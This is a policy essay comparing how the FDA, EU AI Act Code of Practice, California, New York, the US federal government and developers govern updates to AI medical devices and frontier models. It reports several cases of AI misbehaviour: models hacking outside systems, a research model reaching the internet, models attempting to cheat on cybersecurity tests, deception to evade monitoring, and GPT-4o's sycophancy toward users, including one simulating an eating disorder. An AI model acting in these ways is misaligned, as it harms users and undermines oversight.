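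Repeating the benchmarks is a better way to detect a change by the supplier, because the questions stay the same. Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that a manufacturer could rerun a test every night to detect unannounced changes to a cloud company's model. But if the program holds 10,000 conversations a day, thousands of patients may already have used the new model by the time the test runs. Version pinning, in which the supplier keeps running one fixed version for the manufacturer until an agreed date, is safer because it prevents unannounced changes.

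### Changes by the manufacturer and by the supplier

The FDA distinguishes between updates by the device manufacturer and updates by the foundation model's developer. The options it is considering for updates range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before release. One possible mechanism is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Lenz points out that the existing quality rules require a manufacturer to retest a released product when it changes the design, but nothing triggers that retest if the supplier changes the model without the manufacturer's knowledge.

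The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls. It also proposes that a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a file of confidential information, such as the model's architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to prove its device safe and effective.

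The commitment to announce updates would probably help manufacturers most, since they can test the finished device without knowing how the supplier trained the model, but they have to know about a change to test it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose information, and it asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Manufacturers could create an incentive by preferring suppliers whose files made clearance easier.

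### The comments and the FDA's next steps

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups of healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument against holding doctors responsible is convincing, since a doctor can't detect a change in a model from a few odd answers. But the device manufacturer and the supplier of the model may be different companies. If the FDA holds only the manufacturer responsible, the manufacturer needs information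 that the supplier may not want to share. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, calls for risk-based oversight that leaves room for innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on the views of device manufacturers, foundation model suppliers and healthcare systems. The Chamber supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device from the framework. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

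At a conference in Boston in October, US and UK regulators discussed streamlined frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, sees the American approach as a potential model for regulators worldwide, according to the FDA (2026).

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI devices in general. Final rules for generative devices could take much longer, as final rules did after the 2019 discussion paper. According to Covington, the agency made policy through individual decisions while those rules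 were pending, and accepted its first change plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

### UpDoc: a fixed calculator behind a conversation

In one such decision, on 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc and its PCCP through a 510(k). The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, chat or voice. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. The predicate was an older insulin calculator without a conversational interface, and UpDoc's manufacturer did no clinical testing.

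McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company behind UpDoc announced what it called the first cleared software device with patient-facing large language models. But the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, and MedTech Dive wrote after the August discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. These accounts may differ over what counts as the regulated function, since the FDA's public documents describe UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational way to enter data.

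According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change made to the calculator under the plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same data and treatment plan must always lead to the same dose. The manufacturer may change default settings, add new insulins and dosing options, improve the interface and accept data from new sources. Updated software must pass every automated test, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

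The public documents don't specify whether the language model is fixed. They don't name a model or a version, and none of the five kinds of permitted change covers replacing one. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found press reports from 2024 that the company used OpenAI's GPT-4 and several Google models, but nothing linking a particular version to the cleared device.

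The design limits the errors a language model can make, but does not make it harmless. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the model records 150, the calculator will work out a dose for the wrong number. By default, UpDoc limits each adjustment to 20%, so a dose of 40 units could rise to 48 at most. Recording a number wrongly is much less dangerous than inventing a dose, and it is easier to test for because there is a right answer for every recorded number.

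### When the supplier retires the model

Suppose the FDA cleared an insulin app, built like UpDoc, that used version A of a supplier's language model. The supplier then announces that it will switch off version A in 90 days and offers version B. The app's manufacturer can't keep the cleared device as it is. It also can't let the supplier redirect patients' messages to version B without reviewing, approving and documenting the change, which the quality rules require even if no new clearance is necessary.

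The manufacturer should first check its predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If the plan does not cover a new language model, the manufacturer must decide whether the change is significant enough to require a new 510(k). To find out, it runs the old model (version A) and the new one (version B) on the same 2,000 test conversations while version A is still available. Version A records ten blood sugar values wrongly and version B six, but five of version B's errors are new, and two of those turn a dangerously low value into a high one.

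The decision then depends on the rest of the device. If the app already shows patients every number and requires them to confirm it, and tests show that they catch such errors, the manufacturer may be able to justify documenting the change without a new submission. If the number goes straight to the calculator, version B introduces a new overdose risk, and the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

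The manufacturer may not get clearance in time. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc after receiving the submission, and a review of the same length would leave this manufacturer five days for testing and paperwork. It cannot return to version A once the supplier has switched it off. The app can still disable chat and voice and let patients type their numbers on a keypad. The chat program for surgical patients has no such fallback, so its manufacturer would have to take it out of use.

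A change plan could have prepared for this. For the insulin app, it might have included these commitments:

| Part of the plan | Possible commitment |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A newer language model for collecting data, with the dose calculation unchanged |
| Trigger | The supplier's notice that it will retire the current version |
| Test | 3,000 new conversations, covering the accents and languages of the app's users |
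| Pass mark | No wrong value reaches the calculator |
| Release | Two weeks of silent running beside the old version, then a gradual switch |
| If version B fails | Keypad entry only, until another model passes |

Passing this test would show with 95% confidence that a wrong value reaches the calculator in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations. The plan should also require the manufacturer to save version A's outputs. The FDA's guidance on change plans calls for comparing each update with the original device, but when version C arrives, nobody will be able to run version A on new conversations. The manufacturer could compare the two versions only on the saved conversations, which its developers may by then know too well.

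The FDA could reasonably accept such a plan because the language model has one narrow task with answers that people can check. A similar plan for the chat program would need a test covering every kind of advice it gives, and the FDA would have to trust the manufacturer to score it. For software like that, requiring a new submission for each new model is safer until the agency has more experience.

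Even a good plan does not bind the supplier, so the manufacturer needs a contract that keeps the current model running long enough to test its replacement and, if the replacement fails the planned tests, to complete a full FDA review. Judging by UpDoc's 85-day review, six months' notice before the current model is withdrawn would be a sensible minimum.

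## Release and update rules for frontier models

A company that supplies the language model behind an insulin app or a recruitment tool may have its own duties if the model is powerful enough. Most of these duties apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In regulating them, lawmakers worry less about wrong diagnoses than about a model that helps someone build a weapon, breaks into computer networks or escapes its developer's control.

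No law in the EU or the United States requires a frontier model to pass an authority's examination before release. Developers test their own models and report the results to an authority, the public or both. In the summer of 2026, however, the US federal government restricted models from two companies, and it has not published the rules it now applies.

Suppose a developer tests a chat model and releases it in January. In June, without retraining the model, the developer connects it to a web browser and lets it work alone on a task for a whole day. The model may now be able to break into a company's network, which it couldn't do when it only answered questions. Whether the developer has to repeat the January tests depends on which rules apply.

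### What the EU requires before release

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

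Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. The experts finished the Code in July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The lead drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

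Before release, a company that has signed the Code must work out how its model could cause large-scale harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards and repeat the process. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large groups of people or of powerful decision-makers.

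The company sets its own standard for "acceptable" in a document called a Framework. For the four required risks, this standard consists of measurable levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. The company must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company looked for them early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

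All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the reasons for accepting the risk. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, so that the AI Office can check for them later.

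The company must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. This description is a little like the list of changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but it doesn't have the same legal effect, because the AI Office doesn't authorise the planned changes and describing a change doesn't exempt it from a new assessment.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for accepting the risk, but it doesn't have to include all the test results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full results.

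CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it. That judgement seems right for the amount of evidence a company must produce, but the company still decides whether the evidence is good enough and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

### Which later changes reopen the assessment

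A company that has signed the Code must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk have been materially undermined. Further training, new tools and more computing power per answer can all undermine them. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a full new assessment and update the report before users get the changed model. In the example, the browser and the day-long tasks would probably need new tests before release, even though the model is the same one that passed in January.

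A company may also have to reassess a model it has not changed. This may happen when customers build the model into new kinds of products, a similar model from another company causes a serious incident, or researchers invent a better way to test for dangerous abilities. An unchanged chat model can become more dangerous as people find ways to make it do more, much as an unchanged X-ray program can perform worse when its patients change. In these cases the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report, with no fixed deadline.

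The Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "materially", so the company has to judge each change for itself, much as a device manufacturer does under the FDA's flowchart. As a safeguard, each company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. A company that makes a small change every month and considers each one immaterial must still assess their combined effect twice a year. CERRE recommended a similar periodic check for high-risk AI systems.

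The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter, often automated tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of extra training.

Full assessments limit how fast a company can make material changes. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about a month, is considered appropriate for most evaluations. A company that made a material change every month would keep its evaluators working almost continuously.

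### Models no riskier than an earlier one

Developers often release a smaller, cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. The Code reduces their work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, and the new one has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm.
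2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model meets the conditions for that risk. If the model meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, since it would have to be no more capable than an old one.

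A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but models that were on the market before the Code appeared also qualify unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new small model with a 2024 model that nobody has assessed under the Code. The danger is probably small for models weak enough to pass that comparison.

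It is less clear whether a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next one. The Code allows developers to ignore minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. If each model could serve as the reference for its successor, those gains could add up, as losses do in bio-creep. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that developers always compare a new model with one that went through the full assessment.

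If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. The newer model can stay on sale in the meantime unless the developer has reason to consider its risk unacceptable.

### When another company modifies the model

EU rules for a changed model depend on who changed it. If the original provider trains it further, the result is legally the same model, however much it has changed, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider's duties continue, including the duty to reassess after a material change.

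A customer that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^25 operations. A customer that adapts it using 10^24 operations, about 1% of that, takes on no provider duties. It would need to use more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which few customers could afford. If a customer can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the European Commission (2025) uses one-third of the 10^25 threshold instead. Even above the limit, the customer's duties generally cover only what it changed, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

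This limit is easy to apply, but it is based on how much computing a modification uses rather than how it changes the model. A customer can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Code leaves that problem to the original provider, whose safeguards have to be robust enough against people who retrain the model to remove them. A provider can watch for such retraining if customers do it on the provider's servers, but not if they can download the model.

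A customer below the limit may still have duties under the separate rules for high-risk AI systems once these take effect, for instance if it turns the model into a recruitment tool.

### Monitoring, incidents and enforcement

After release, companies that have signed the Code must gather information that could change their judgment of the model's risk. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and searching known malicious software for signs that criminals are using the model. A company that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

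A company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the reasoning it writes out before answering, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards because a safeguard can hide an ability without removing it. The company normally can't stop evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. Hospitals and researchers, by contrast, have no general right to test a manufacturer's medical AI in this way.

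The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

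While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must analyse the cause, including the instructions that led to the harmful output. The Code also requires companies to set up record-keeping before an incident occurs, since they might otherwise overwrite or lose the evidence.

The AI Act gives the Commission power to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

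The Commission needs skilled staff to use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to enforce the whole Act. They observed that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI development.

### California and New York

California was the first US state with a law specifically on frontier model safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. The amended requirements begin on 1 January 2027, according to the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

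Both states cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

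In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish the report at release, so people outside the company may not have time to read it first.

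Neither state requires the developer to prove that the model is safe. As originally passed, the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law contains no such ban. It allows the attorney general to sue a large developer that violates its own published framework, so a company that promises not to release models above a certain level of risk can be fined for releasing one. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are much harder to violate.

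Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. For the June change, one developer might count the browser as a substantial modification because it lets the model do new things, while another might count only retraining. This flexibility means that two companies could make the same change and both comply with the law, even though only one would have to tell the public.

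Under the state laws, giving a model to a company's own employees is not deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. But large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. If the developer in the example let its engineers use the browser version from April, the public might hear nothing until June, but the state could learn of the risk earlier.

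*California SB 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York defines an incident more narrowly than the EU does. Its definition includes harm on a catastrophic scale, but includes theft of a model or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

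Suppose the model with the browser breaks into a company's servers and copies some files, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. The developer would probably have to report this to the EU AI Office within five days, but not to New York. This gap is serious because such break-ins have already happened. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, mentions many recent cases of models hacking outside systems.

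Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far below the EU's maximum. New York will also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which registers the company, its owners and its contact persons. The state doesn't examine the model before accepting the statement.

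### The federal government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on the security of advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement.

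Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models under export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and people. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, whose ability to find and exploit security flaws had alarmed officials. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone.

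On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a limited set of approved organisations, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. The department's action against Anthropic ended on 1 July, when both Anthropic models returned after 19 days. A week later, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a general release.

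These events led several commentators to say that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The journalist Lee (2026) made this claim in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, while GPT-5.6 was still on hold. Conner (2026) makes the case at greater length in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October. In the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote, he argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. OpenAI had "voluntarily" agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose access to the market.

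The description fits June and July, when the companies waited for permission before releasing their models widely. It is less certain that every new model now needs permission. The government used export controls against one company, and OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but still hadn't published it when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

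A normal licensing system also publishes its conditions, as the FDA does for medical devices. A frontier developer may have learned the federal conditions in private, but outsiders can't tell which test results the government wants to see, or whether the June change to a model the government had already cleared would require a second clearance. The only known remedy after release is the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, and it cut off both safe and dangerous uses.

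Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. The article suggests that the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models may have played a part. Conner is also suspicious but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would preserve the government's useful ability to act within days, as it did in June, while making the power harder to use against a company for political reasons.

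### The developers' own gates

Developers also set rules for themselves, and the EU Code and the state laws turn some of these into legal obligations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to customers. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated computing environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests whether it follows instructions as intended and monitors it closely. When customers get it, the company also has to guard against deliberate misuse.

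OpenAI adopted some of these controls after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Medical device recalls are all much slower, but OpenAI can act this quickly only on models running on its own computers.

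The review before staff use is well justified. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by staff, and that existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Staff use worked like the limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend for very uncertain risks, but even a few employees can do damage if the model can attack outside systems.

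In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation should amount to a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aim and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings surprises.

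OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the main document for later changes. Its April 2025 version covers new frontier models before release, and existing models when a significant change in how OpenAI offers them means the earlier reports no longer apply. The June change would probably count, since a day of unsupervised work with a browser is quite different from answering questions. As in the two states, the company decides which changes are significant.

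OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, shortly after finding that a new model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level under the existing framework, the first time the company had done so for any model. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards, which counts against the suspicion, raised by the timing, that OpenAI was rewriting the rules to suit Astra. The new monitoring also requires extra computing, which Constantin puts at about 20%.

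Other developers have set numerical thresholds for reassessing a model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

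Triggers based on training compute or elapsed time leave less room for argument than "substantially modified". But a compute trigger would miss the browser connection added in June, because connecting a browser takes no training. A time limit would catch it eventually, but perhaps months after customers had started to use it. A good rule therefore needs a separate trigger for new tools and longer unsupervised work, as the EU Code has.

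The companies' rules can also leave out risks that the law includes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU Code and the California law. In it, the company estimates the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires every assessment to cover.

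Outside assessors could find such gaps sooner than a regulator that only reads reports. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI set up this pilot itself, so it offers less assurance than an inspection the company can't refuse.

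### The rules side by side

| Rules | Before release | Changes that reopen the question | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office, which need not approve it | Any material change in abilities, tools or use; important new evidence; normally every six months for the most capable models | Monitoring, access for outside evaluators, incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
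| California SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | A "substantially modified version", by the developer's own criteria | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus registration of the company | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours for most incidents |
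| US federal government | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release; conditions unpublished | Unknown | No published monitoring duties; export controls used once to force a withdrawal |
| OpenAI's own rules | Reviews before staff use and before customer use | Significant changes in how it offers a model | Monitoring, power to halt jobs, disclosure of incidents |

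## What carries over from devices to frontier models

Since 2023 many people have argued, usually under the slogan "an FDA for AI", that each frontier model should need an authority's approval before release. Neither EU nor US law requires this. The slogan covers several tools that lawmakers could adopt separately, and some suit frontier models much better than others.

### Arguments for an approval gate

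The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes a detailed case for borrowing from the FDA. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models with Class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk class. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices and more novel, and that their risks could be just as severe.

Its main proposal is an approval gate just before a model becomes widely available. The developer would have to prove to a regulator that the model is safe, using outside audits, its own tests and small trials in real conditions. Products that use the model in high-risk areas would go through a second gate. Developers would also describe the changes they plan or can foresee, much as in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

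The institute admits that the necessary benchmarks and standards did not yet exist. Its approval gate would therefore begin with disclosure and exploratory tests, and the regulator would set stricter requirements as it learned. Drug regulation developed in a similar way, as Carpenter and Ezell describe in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A 1906 law let the US government act only against drugs already on sale. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

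### Where the model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator knows which molecule it is judging, which company is responsible and what is likely to go wrong. Reviewers know to look for liver damage, for example, and can estimate how often it occurs. Frontier AI has no comparable list of harms with known probabilities.

They consider this one of the two greatest obstacles. The other is enforcement, since a developer could train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules, although training takes so much computing that a secret project may be detected. They don't call approval impossible, and they expect lighter rules and better tests to help prepare for it. But they also see a danger in this gradual approach, because the worst harm could occur before strict rules are in place.

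The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, where regulators can check whether a product does its job. For the underlying model, the report says the possible harms probably can't be listed in advance, and it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. The insulin app supports the first point, since its language model has a narrow task with right answers. But a model that can break into networks is dangerous in any product, so checking only applications would miss the risks that worry lawmakers most.

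AI Now also finds that the FDA is most powerful before sale, when a company can earn nothing without its permission, and much weaker afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell report that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had after five years fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that allows a frontier model's release in return for promised research should expect similar trouble unless it can suspend the model when the research doesn't arrive.

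*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation, but complete several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

### The debate in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, likened a planned executive order to FDA drug testing, according to SmarterX. President Trump postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the order (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the version he signed in June ended the prospect of an FDA for AI by ruling out mandatory licensing.

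The export controls on Anthropic's models followed within days and changed the argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI. But in July it wrote that the White House's informal process might be worse, because an established agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. That is a significant concession from an opponent of licensing. Cato wants Congress to set clear limits, with published reasons and a chance to appeal. Its criticism also applies to the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, because developers would still be left guessing if approval began before anyone had set the standards for passing.

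*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that any such gate could slow progress across the whole economy by delaying frontier models, and that large companies can survive the delay but startups and university laboratories can't. Delay does have drawbacks, but a gate limited to the most expensive models would affect few startups directly. The risk to competition is greater if the gate also covers small companies that adapt those models, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter duties for them.

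In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval process, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). He said that a drug maker spends about a billion dollars convincing the FDA and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A rival idea is a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf under government supervision. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one.

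### What a device reviewer can rely on

All these proposals require a regulator to approve something definite. A device has an intended use; the X-ray program, for example, is meant to find collapsed lungs. A frontier model may write a poem, repair software and discuss chest pain within an hour. A regulator could instead approve the conditions of use: which tools the model may operate, how long it may work unsupervised, and who may use the version with fewer safeguards. Connecting the January chat model to a browser in June would then clearly count as a change. This works less well when customers retrain the model or build it into their own software, since the developer may not know what they have done.

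A device also has a measurable pass mark. Frontier models can have one for particular abilities, for example based on how many of 100 practice networks a model breaks into. Even those scores need careful interpretation, because in one set of cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, every model sometimes attempted to cheat. For harms that nobody has seen yet, testers have to invent scenarios. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests run before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

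A stable version for comparison is the easiest part to carry over from device oversight. A developer can store the January model and run it again years later if it also saves the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model. A device test must show that a new X-ray program is no worse than the old one, but a test of a new chat model should often show that it is no better than the old one at something dangerous, such as designing weapons. The old version should have had a full assessment, as with the EU Code's reference models.

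Harm is much easier to observe in some cases than in others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can, in principle, look at every conversation, whereas the X-ray program's manufacturer may never learn what happened to a patient. But a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. Somebody will notice a break-in at a hospital, but perhaps nobody will notice that a thousand people made worse decisions because a chatbot agreed with them. Developers can partly make up for this by having people review random samples of conversations and by studying volunteers over several months.

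Withdrawal can be faster than for any physical device if the developer controls every copy, and impossible if it doesn't.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested these mechanisms at large scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

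OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

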